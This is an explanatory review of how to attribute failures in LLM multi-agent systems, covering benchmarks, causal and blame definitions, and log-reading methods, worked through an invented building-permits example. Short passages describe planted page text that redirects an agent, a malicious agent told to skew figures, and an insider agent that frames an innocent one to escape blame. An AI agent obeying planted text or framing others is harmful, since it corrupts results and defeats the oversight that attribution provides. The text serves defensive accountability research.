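# Identifying faulty or malicious agents after a multi-agent system fails

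## How a team of agents fails, and what evidence is left

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages to complete a task. An agent is a program that receives messages, decides what to do next and does it. In most current systems, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes the decisions. Developers build these systems for programming, research and web search because several agents can divide a task, specialise and work in parallel. When the result is wrong or harmful, somebody has to work out which agent, and if possible which exact step, caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution.

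### The permits team

In an invented example, a team of five agents has to find out how many building permits a city issued in 2024. One of them, the Orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the pieces and decides when the work is finished. At step 1 the Orchestrator asks the Searcher, which can browse the web, for the city's monthly permit figures for 2024. The Searcher finds a table on the city's website with columns for 2023 and 2024. At step 2 it sends back twelve numbers labelled "2024" that it copied from the 2023 column. At step 3 the Coder writes a program that adds them up and gets 4,120. At step 4 the Checker approves the total, and at step 5 the Writer reports that the city issued 4,120 permits in 2024, when it actually issued 4,870.

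A step is one action or message by one agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put the attribution problem in the form that many later studies use, and they assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. The record of all the steps in a run is the trace, or log. Suppose that the permits team's trace holds the five messages and the address of the page the Searcher opened, but not the page's content. (Real traces are much longer. Those that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* averaged more than 15,000 lines.)

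Anyone who opens the city's page can find the mistake in a minute. The Coder's sum is correct and the Writer reported it accurately, so the wrong number came in at step 2. The page doesn't show why the Searcher sent the wrong column.

### Faulty, compromised or malicious

Perhaps the Searcher misread the table. An agent that errs unintentionally is faulty, and this kind of error is ordinary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. In 11% of them, an agent had misread or dropped something it had observed. Bad decisions made with adequate information were more common (42%), as were invented facts (26%). These shares are rough because a language model read the runs, following a written protocol, and no human checked the categories.

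Somebody may instead have hidden a line of text in the page instructing any AI reader to take the left-hand column. The Searcher would then be a compromised agent, meaning an honest agent whose behavior was changed by something it read. A third possibility is that whoever supplied the Searcher had told it to understate recent construction. It would then be a malicious agent, meaning one built or instructed to make the system fail.

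All of these histories leave the same five messages, but a fuller trace would separate some of them. If the log included the page as the Searcher received it, it would show the hidden line. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, relies on such records. A language model compares an agent's memory with the original task, looks for planted content, and marks whether the trouble began with the agent itself, an incoming message or a tool's output. But a log without planted text does not show that the agent was honest. If the Searcher's training, rather than a written instruction, disposes it to pick the wrong column, its log will look like that of an agent that misread.

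*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the honest agents in a team also cannot tell faulty agents from adversarial ones. Faulty agents follow the rules of the exchange but give wrong answers, while adversarial agents break the rules. The paper calls both kinds "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may misbehave in any way. The paper's defence does not need the distinction, because each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards some of the lowest, whatever the reason for the low score.

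Some papers don't distinguish faulty agents from malicious ones. *BRA-Audit* (2026) uses "malicious agents" to cover attacks, invented facts and broken tools, whether or not anyone intended harm. That is sensible when the aim is to stop bad information from spreading, but not when the aim is to assign blame. Readers should check how a paper defines "malicious agents" before concluding that its method detects malice.

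Compromise also makes it harder to decide *which* agent to name. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts attackers by position: outsiders who control web pages or services, users of the system, members of the agent team, and attackers in shared infrastructure such as the message router. Text from an outside attacker can pass through several honest agents before it reaches one with the power to do damage. Suppose the hidden line had been addressed to the Writer, and the Searcher had copied it along with the figures. The Writer would have done the harm, the Searcher would have let the text in, and the person at fault would be outside the team.

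### Failures that belong to the design

In the original story, the Searcher is at least the right agent to investigate first. Even that becomes doubtful if the Orchestrator asks for "the permit figures" without naming a year, and the designer gives the Checker only the Coder's program and its total, not the city's page. The Searcher has then made a defensible choice, and the Checker has checked everything it could see. The answer is still wrong, and replacing an agent would not help. Somebody has to rewrite the request and show the Checker the city's page.

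Cemri and colleagues catalogued failures of all these sorts in MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which has become a common reference. Six experts first read 150 traces from five software frameworks, each spending more than 20 hours, and noted whatever went wrong without using a prepared list. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and redrafted the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect.) The final list has 14 failure modes in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model, whose agreement with the human experts had a kappa of 0.77, then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

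| Category | Share | Most frequent modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is over (12.4%); departing from the task's specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | about 24% | checking wrongly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

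The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are best read as shares of all the labels rather than of the runs. A single run often gets several labels. Wang and colleagues applied the same list to their own failed runs and assigned an average of 2.9 modes to each.

The 44% of failures in the table's top row include some in which an agent did something wrong, such as repeatedly redoing a finished step. Cemri and colleagues put these under system design because they think a better workflow would have prevented them, though they concede that some failures in this category also reflect the limits of the underlying model. Their experiments are better evidence than their labels that system design causes failures. They changed the design of ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester, while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Clearer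 role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a new step that checked the program against the overall goal of the task raised it by 15.6. Since the model hadn't changed, some of the earlier failures were due to the system's design. Success rates stayed low even with these changes. The models date from 2025 or before, so the mix of failures in current systems may well be different.

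The software around the agents can fail too. Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts named the responsible agent and step. Of these runs, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team organised around an orchestrator. Using a plain text search of the raw logs rather than anyone's judgement, Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator with an error. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. Those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but a label that names the web-browsing agent, for example, leaves out how the run ended.

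A team of agents can also fail when each part behaves acceptably. Yang and colleagues describe harmless fragments of a request that become harmful once agents assemble them, and truthful reports that lead a group to a false belief. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that when many agents share in a decision, perhaps no single one is fully responsible, and that the law already has a model for this in companies, which are liable as single entities in place of their employees. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) said the biggest problems came from coordination between agents rather than from individual tool failures, though this is a single respondent's remark.

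### What an investigator has to work with

The trace is the obvious place to begin, if there is one. Cemri and colleagues had to leave the commercial system Manus out of their collection because such platforms may not release full traces. A trace usually contains errors besides the one that caused the failure, so an error is weak evidence that the agent who made it is to blame. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 traces for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome, such as a failed download or a wrong click. They found at least one in 75.2% of the failed runs and in 54.3% of the successful ones.

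In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. The log therefore often holds the evidence an investigator needs. Even so, one investigator may blame the Searcher for the wrong column while another blames the Checker, whose job was to catch it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert annotators disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. Language models can also read the logs, but the best method in Zhang and colleagues' first tests named the right agent only about half the time.

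If the system still works, the investigator can run it again. She restores the state just before step 2, puts in the 2024 column, and sees whether the Writer now reports 4,870. This replay tests whether the Searcher's error was decisive, meaning that correcting it turns the failure into a success. The replay requires a saved state and the same model. It also needs a control, because a language model's output varies from run to run and a second attempt may succeed by chance. As a control, Huang and colleagues also replayed runs with nothing changed.

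Another source of evidence is the pattern of messages, including who wrote to whom and whose messages differ from the rest. With one Searcher there is little to compare. If the Orchestrator had sent three Searchers to the same page, and two of them had returned figures that sum to 4,870, the one that differed would have been visible before anyone opened the page. This comparison only works if the three err independently. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may agree because they share a model, prompt or source, and three copies of one model could easily misread the same table in the same way.

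All of this assumes the log can be trusted. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) object in *HANSARD* that in a multi-agent system "the record is produced by the suspects". Du and Chen (2026) similarly argue in *Audita* that logs kept for debugging do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. Their remedy is a signed record, in which each agent attaches to its message a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each message also cites the earlier messages it acts on. In the permits case, such a record would prove that the wrong figures came from the holder of the Searcher's key, and that the Coder only added them up and passed on the total. It would not show whether the Searcher misread the figures or lied about them.

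An agent's past conduct is indirect evidence on that last point. A thousand correct lookups make a slip the more likely explanation, whereas ten earlier errors that all understated new construction would suggest something other than a slip. A reputation score summarizes this history as a number. The history shows what the agent tends to do rather than what it did at step 2, and it exists only if the agent has kept the same identity throughout.

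### What the finding is for

How sure an investigator needs to be before accusing an agent depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *c* be the harm from accusing an innocent agent and *m* the harm from letting the responsible one go. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is responsible, accusing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*c* and not accusing it has an expected harm of *pm*. Accusing is better only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*). This threshold is 20% if missing the culprit is four times as harmful as a false accusation, and 90% if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as missing the culprit.

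Blaming the wrong agent does relatively little harm when the goal is repair. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which developers test a system, find the component that failed, change it and test again. A developer who wrongly blames the Searcher loses an afternoon rewriting its instructions, and the next test will probably expose the mistake. A ranked list of suspects is therefore good enough. The method from In and colleagues produces one by ranking steps by how many experts blamed them.

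Mistakes about whether to exclude an agent do more harm in both directions. A malicious Searcher that stays on the team can do the same again, while removing an innocent one loses a good agent and leaves the real cause in place. An attacker may even want the wrong agent removed. Du and Chen describe an insider that issues a harmful command whenever a certain innocent agent has sent a message, cites that message as the reason, and otherwise behaves normally. If the run were replayed without the message, the harm would not occur, so the innocent agent would appear to be at fault. Removing the right agent doesn't repair the damage either. Yang and colleagues point out that the effects may already have spread to memory, files and credentials. If the team saved the figure 4,120 for later use, it will still be there after the Searcher has gone.

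Liability falls on people and companies. Du and Chen list the parties who want an answer as the operator, who must make repairs, the insurer, who must price the damage, the regulator, and the vendor of the suspected component. Any of them may have a reason to dispute the log. Sardianos and colleagues ask investigators to separate what happened, what caused it and who is responsible, because each question requires its own standard of evidence. The Searcher's message may have caused the false report, but the responsible party could be the Searcher's vendor, the operator who published without checking, or whoever planted text on the page. European law already requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep records, but Sardianos and colleagues note that a proposal to make causation easier for claimants to prove has been withdrawn.

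Du and Chen designed Audita for this setting. It reports a cause only after a replay confirms that removing that cause lowers the risk of the harm. When the evidence is insufficient, Audita names no agent, so it will miss some agents that did cause harm.

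## What it means to say that one agent caused the failure

The statement that the Searcher caused the false permit count is a claim about what would have happened if the Searcher had sent the right column. Philosophers call such claims counterfactual, and most research on failure attribution uses one to define blame.

### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues write *τ* for the trace of a run and *Z*(*τ*) for its result, which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run in which agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Keep everything before step *t*, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the resulting run *τ*′. Then

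Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run has several, Zhang and colleagues blame the one with the smallest *t*.

In the permits run, the Searcher's error is decisive because using the right column would have produced the right total. The Checker's error is also decisive if it can open the city's page and has instructions to compare the figures with their source, because doing so at step 4 would have led it to send the figures back for correction. The Searcher is blamed because its error came first, at step 2.

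Choosing the earliest error is a convention, since either correction would have saved the run. *DCFA* (2026), an attribution method that uses the same definition, defends it on practical grounds, arguing that the decisive error is the most useful place to make a repair and is more useful for this than a list of every mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also keeps the earliest-error rule, though it acknowledges that several steps may pass the test.

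Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, however harmless it was. Suppose the Orchestrator misspelled the city's name at step 1 and the Searcher found the right page anyway. If someone corrects the spelling and then makes every later step correct too, the run succeeds, and the misspelling counts as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling* has a better wording, in which the rest of the run unfolds from the correction. The Searcher would then send the 2023 column again and the run would still fail, so the misspelling would not count as decisive.

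The definition describes an ideal test that many attribution methods never carry out. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have reversed the failure, without rerunning anything.

### The missed recovery

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a verifier whose job is to catch such inventions lets it through, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then. In the permits run, this rule picks out the Checker, because the team could still have recovered after step 2, but after step 4 no remaining agent had the job of looking at the city's page.

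Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of the run fails. Outputs vary from run to run, so the Writer might by luck have opened the page and noticed the mistake. A successful continuation therefore probably exists until the Writer sends its report, and under a strict reading, the Writer would be to blame. Blaming the Checker instead requires considering the agents' job descriptions, and Chen and colleagues do call their principle "role-aware". If the designer had shown the Checker only the Coder's program, no agent after step 2 would have been in a position to catch the error, and the blame would return to the Searcher.

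The more useful rule depends on what the investigator wants to do. If the Searcher misreads one table in a thousand and the Checker approves whatever it receives, the Checker needs the repair. But if the Searcher is malicious, the missed-recovery rule blames the Checker, which is honest but careless, instead of the attacker. The choice of rule also affects measured accuracy. A method that names the Searcher would be right under Zhang and colleagues' rule and wrong under Chen and colleagues', so scores against the Who&When and TraceElephant labels are not directly comparable.

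### Two errors, each of them enough

Suppose the Searcher sends the 2023 column and the Coder's program independently leaves out December. Correcting only the Searcher's error gives a total of 4,460, which omits the 410 permits from December 2024. Correcting only the Coder's error gives 4,120. Both totals are wrong, so neither error is decisive, and under the formula no agent is to blame, even though two made serious mistakes.

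Lawyers know the underlying test as "but-for": but for this act, the harm would not have occurred. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more permissive account in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Let *S* = 1 if the Searcher sends the wrong column, *C* = 1 if the Coder drops December, and *F* = 1 if the report is wrong. Since either error is enough, *F* = max(*S*, *C*). An event is then an actual cause of the failure if it meets three conditions:

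1. The event and the failure both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, changing the event removes the failure. Further restrictions make sure that the event is enough to bring the failure about in that setting.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "the Searcher sent the wrong column and the city's page was blue" would qualify.)

If *C* is set to 0, as though the Coder had made no mistake, the report is wrong exactly when the Searcher errs, so the Searcher's error is a cause. By the same argument with *S* set to 0, the Coder's error is also a cause.

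*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightens the second condition by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. Because the Coder did drop December, we can't test the Searcher's error by supposing that the Coder kept it, so the Searcher's error is no longer a cause by itself. Instead, the two errors together are the cause, and each is part of it. An investigator would list both agents under either version. Halpern also proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all versions of the definition, so decisive errors stay on the list and other errors may be added.

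The modified version works especially well when one error pre-empts another. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The equivalent in an agent team would be a sound Coder and a Checker that wrongly replaces any total above 4,500 with the previous year's. In the actual run the total was 4,120, so the Checker replaced nothing. If the Searcher had sent the right column, the total would have been 4,870, and the Checker would have replaced it with 4,120. Correcting step 2 would therefore not change the report, so the Searcher's error is not a cause under the but-for test. Halpern's definition lets the investigator hold fixed the fact that the Checker replaced nothing. With that fixed, the right column produces the right report, so the Searcher's error was a cause. The Checker's fault was not, though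 a developer would still want to find it before the next run.

The investigator still has to use judgement. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) points out that two closely related models of the same events can lead to different verdicts, and that there may be no single right model. If the investigator's model has no variable for whether the Checker opened the city's page, the Checker's failure to open it cannot be a cause. Halpern considers this dependence on the model a strength, because people then argue about what the model should contain. Some versions of the account also rule out possibilities less normal than what actually happened. That would explain the appeal of the missed-recovery rule, since opening the page is the Checker's job and nobody expected the Writer to do it.

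### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines degrees of responsibility. An agent that is a cause has degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. An agent that is not a cause has degree 0. In their election example, each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 vote has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

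When the Searcher and the Coder each make an error that would cause the failure on its own, *k* is 1 and each has degree 1/2. Suppose instead that the Orchestrator sends five Searchers to the page and accepts the majority's figures. If three send the 2023 column, correcting any one of them reverses the majority, so each of the three has degree 1 and the two that were right have degree 0. If all five send the 2023 column, two others must be corrected before correcting a third reverses the majority, so *k* is 2 and each has degree 1/3.

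The agents' degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. Those of the three wrong Searchers add up to 3. An agent's degree also falls as more agents make the same mistake, which is a problem if the operator removes agents whose degree exceeds some threshold. If five copies of one model misread a table in the same way, each would have a lower degree than if only three had.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what an agent knew before it acted. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible. Suppose the Coder could have opened the city's page but believed there was only a 2% chance that the Searcher's label was wrong. Its decision not to look has degree of responsibility 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if there is no failure, so its degree of blame is 0.02. The calculation can also use what the agent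 *should* have believed, as a court might with a doctor who had not read about a drug's side effects. That would raise the Checker's blame, because it was instructed to look. Neither degree depends on intention, so a careless Searcher and a lying one could have the same degree of responsibility.

### Dividing the blame

Dividing a bill or a penalty requires shares that add up to the total, and the usual tool from game theory is the Shapley value. Suppose the permits team fails in 50 of 100 runs. The Searcher errs in all 50, and the Coder also errs in 30 of them. Either error alone is enough to spoil the report. Correcting only the Searcher saves 20 runs, correcting only the Coder saves none, and correcting both saves all 50. The Shapley value credits each agent with the runs its correction saves when corrections are made one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

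| Order of correction | Runs credited to the Searcher | Runs credited to the Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, then Coder | 20 | 30 |
| Coder, then Searcher | 50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 15 |

For *n* agents, let *G*(*A*) be the number of runs saved by correcting every agent in a group *A*. Agent *i*'s share is the sum, over all groups *A* that do not contain *i*, of

[|*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*G*(*A* with *i* added) − *G*(*A*)],

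where |*A*| is the number of agents in the group. Five agents form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and every further agent doubles the number.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, asked which fairness properties a blame rule can have. They measure the team's loss as the gap between its actual result and the best it could have achieved. Four of the properties they consider are:

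- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent whose correction would never help, whoever else is corrected, gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent that changes its behaviour and improves the team's result, while the others stay as they are, does not get more blame.

No rule can have all four properties, and the proof needs only two agents. Each agent chooses 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0, earns 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and earns 0.9 otherwise. At first both choose 0. Either could have earned the team 2 by switching to 2, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 1. Then the first agent switches from 0 to 1, and the team earns 0.9. The second agent's choice now makes no difference, so its blame is 0 by invariance,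 and the first agent's blame is the whole remaining loss of 1.1 by efficiency. The first agent's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result, which violates the fourth property.

The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it must lack the fourth. An operator who fines agents in proportion to their Shapley shares may fine an agent for improving. A simpler rule blames each agent for the loss that correcting it alone would prevent. This rule never punishes improvement, but it blames the Searcher for 20 of the 50 failures and the Coder for none, leaving 30 unexplained. It can also assign more blame than the total loss, as it did in one simulation where any of four agents could have fixed the problem alone.

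Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each group of agents, it takes the loss that correcting the whole group would prevent, splits it equally among the members that matter, and then averages over the groups. In the permits example, the Searcher gets 15 runs and the Coder about 8. The rule assigns less than half of the loss in this example. It satisfies symmetry and invariance but only weaker versions of the other two properties.

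The calculation becomes harder when investigators have to estimate how the agents behave. In simulations, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that putting a best estimate straight into the Shapley formula typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They propose instead giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence. This protects innocent agents but leaves more of the loss unassigned, and they warn that too little blame may encourage bad behaviour. Their experiments used small simulated worlds with known payoffs. For a team of language models, investigators would first have to find out what correcting each group of agents would achieve.

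All these rules assign blame based only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two cars that collide at an intersection. One driver ran a stop sign, but nothing else that driver could have done would have prevented the crash. The other kept below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. These rules would put more blame on the driver who obeyed the law. Rules for agent teams therefore need some account of each agent's duties, or they may blame an agent for not compensating for another agent's violation.

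### When experts disagree

Experts disagree about which step was at fault, as one would expect with so many defensible rules. MP-Bench is a benchmark that In and colleagues built to measure how much they disagree. Of its 289 traces, 169 come from the hand-built Magentic-One (33 steps on average) and 120 from teams assembled by a program (8 steps on average). Three experts, hired after interviews and a trial task, each annotated every trace. They judged each step separately, explained what was wrong and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

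Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as failures, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. From this, In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that a benchmark with one correct answer will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

The ranking of steps by expert votes therefore serves as the answer key. A language model reads the same trace three times, and its answers are combined into a second ranking in the same way. The nDCG score compares the two rankings. Each step earns credit based on its expert votes, with less credit the lower the model ranks it, and a perfect ordering scores 1. Suppose all three experts mark the Searcher's step and one also marks the Checker's, while the model ranks the Checker's step first and the Searcher's second. If credit is proportional to votes, the model scores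 about 0.80. If only the Searcher's step counted as correct and the model could name only its first choice, it would score 0.

The main results use a version that gives extra weight to steps with many votes and counts only the top five places:

| Method | Hand-built team | Automatically built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
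| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mixture of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Mixing models from different developers helped more than asking one model repeatedly, though going from three readings to ten usually helped too. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, compared the models' explanations with the experts' and gave average scores between 6.1 and 8.3 out of 10. Other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

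In and colleagues conclude from these scores that the benchmarks' design, rather than any lack of ability in the models, explains poor results such as those of Zhang and colleagues, whose best method identified the exact step in only 14.2% of runs. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the one decisive error. In MP-Bench, the experts were told to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake, and the models were prompted to find all errors. Three people who make exhaustive lists will differ over minor mistakes even if they agree about which one caused the failure. The 56.1% is therefore evidence that experts disagree about what counts as an error, but much weaker evidence about whether they disagree over the decisive one. Likewise, a high score shows that a model can find steps that experts criticise, which is easier than working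 out which correction would have prevented the failure.

MP-Bench also used newer models, pooled three readings and gave partial credit. Any of these changes could have raised the scores even if the single label was not the problem. On the long traces from Magentic-One, even the best single model's ranking is far from the experts'.

People also agree fairly well when they use the same rule. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (read in the same way as kappa) of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. Although Chen and colleagues kept a single label per run, one of their methods improved from 17% to 30% of steps correct when the model could see the agents' inputs and set-up as well as their outputs. Earlier benchmarks may therefore have been partly at fault because their logs left out too much, which is a different reason from the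 one In and colleagues give.

Still, the ambiguity they describe is real. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before settling on one answer for each. A model that names the Checker when the official label is the Searcher may not be wrong. Single-label scores probably understate what the models can do, but nobody can tell by how much until someone scores the same answers both ways.

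## Having a language model read the log

The simplest way to use a log is to give it to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure. The investigator gets an answer quickly and doesn't need access to the failed system. Most tests of this method use Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025.

### The Who&When logs

The runs come from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of them, assembling a new team for each task and choosing the agents' names, instructions and tools. Each of these teams contributed one run, and the hand-built Magentic-One contributed the other 58. Papers call the two groups "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted", after how the teams were built. The agents in both groups attempted questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public tests that involve browsing the web, reading files and calculating. The algorithm-generated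 logs have at most 10 steps, while the hand-crafted ones have between 5 and 130.

Three experts each labelled a share of the logs, settled the doubtful cases together and then reviewed one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They spent some of that time visiting websites an agent had opened, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A language model that only reads the log can't do this check, which is needed to find the mistake in the permits case.

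### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- **All at once.** The model gets the question and the whole log, and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step contains a mistake. The search stops at the first "yes".
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

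They ran each procedure with and without the correct answer to the original question. Averaged over both conditions and both groups of logs, the results were:

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two figures that later papers quote most, 53.5% and 14.2%, therefore come from different procedures. On the hand-crafted logs, the highest step-level accuracy among the three procedures was 8.8%. Giving the model the correct answer to the task usually helped. The gain was largest when the model read the generated logs step by step, with accuracy rising from 15.3% to 25.5%.

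Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal between the columns to how much of the log the model sees at once. Comparing all the agents' conduct and considering how the run ended helps the model identify the responsible agent. Identifying the exact step requires finding one detail in a long text, which language models often do badly, and this is easier when the model is shown the text a little at a time.

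In step-by-step reading, a single false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 63% chance of reaching a mistake at step 10 but only a 23% chance of reaching one at step 30. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they sorted the hand-crafted logs into five groups by length. As the logs got longer, the performance of step-by-step reading declined most steeply. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures almost never found the exact step. Agent-level accuracy also fell, but less.

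An answer that is a few steps off may still save a developer time. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labelled one, all-at-once reading was right in 43% of the hand-crafted logs and step-by-step reading in 34%. They also combined the two methods, using the whole log to choose an agent and then checking that agent's steps one by one. This raised step-level accuracy to 12.3%, but it used about 149,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per log, compared with 17,000 for all-at-once reading.

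The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. Although many individual verdicts were wrong, all three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. That may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first. But agent-level accuracy makes these methods look better than they are, because a method that always blamed the web-browsing agent would beat a random guess without reading the log.

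### What newer models can do

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the same job to much stronger models:

| Model | Generated logs: agent | Generated logs: step | Hand-crafted logs: agent | Hand-crafted logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
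| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |

The paper does not give the size of its test set, but every percentage for the generated logs is a multiple of 1/63 and every percentage for the hand-crafted logs is a multiple of 1/28, which implies 63 generated logs and 28 hand-crafted ones. Opus 5 therefore found the right step in 10 of 28 hand-crafted logs (95% confidence interval about 21% to 54%). Its apparent loss to the older Opus 4.8 is a difference of one log. Its lead over GPT-4o, which reached at most 8.8% on the hand-crafted logs with any of the three procedures, is too large to be due to chance.

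Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of those 28 logs (82%). Zheng and colleagues identified the agent as the one that took the step the model chose, so in 13 of them the model must have chosen the wrong step by the right agent. A developer would then know which agent to examine, but not what it did wrong. An 82% chance of being right would also fall short of the 90% needed to justify an accusation when a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed culprit.

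Not every recent model does this well. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max by having them read each of the 184 logs all at once. The three models named the right agent about 62% of the time and the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time. When the step before or after the labelled one also counted as correct, the step score rose to between 46% and 47%, so nearly a third of the answers were off by exactly one step. The models may have found the right message and given it the wrong number, or blamed the instruction just before the mistake or the reply just after it. The paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

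Making the question multiple-choice avoids the numbering problem. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) gave the log's steps as options to Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option instead of writing text. Given the whole log at once, Jev picked the right step in 50.0% of the generated logs and 24.1% of the hand-crafted ones, or about 42% overall. Because Jev is also a different model, this result only hints that some of the low scores come from how the question is asked.

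### Tracing the error back from the symptom

Most of the newer methods make the model work out where information came from before it blames anyone. EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, does this in five stages, which are easiest to follow on the permits run:

1. **Find the symptom.** From the question alone, the model writes down what a successful answer must satisfy, here a count of the permits that the city issued in 2024. It then looks back through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question. This is the Writer's report at step 5.
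2. **Map the log.** The model divides the run into subtasks and draws a link wherever one step uses information from an earlier one. The Searcher's figures go to the Coder, and the Coder's total goes to the Checker and the Writer.
3. **Follow the error.** EMFA follows the links backwards from the report and drops every step that contributed nothing to it. It then goes forwards through the remaining steps, and the model marks where a deviation enters, passes along, changes or gets corrected. Separately, the model looks for loops in which agents keep attempting the same thing without progress.
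4. **Make a shortlist.** The model picks at most two suspects from the chain of errors and two from the loops. It prefers the earliest uncorrected deviation, and treats later steps that merely repeat it as carriers.
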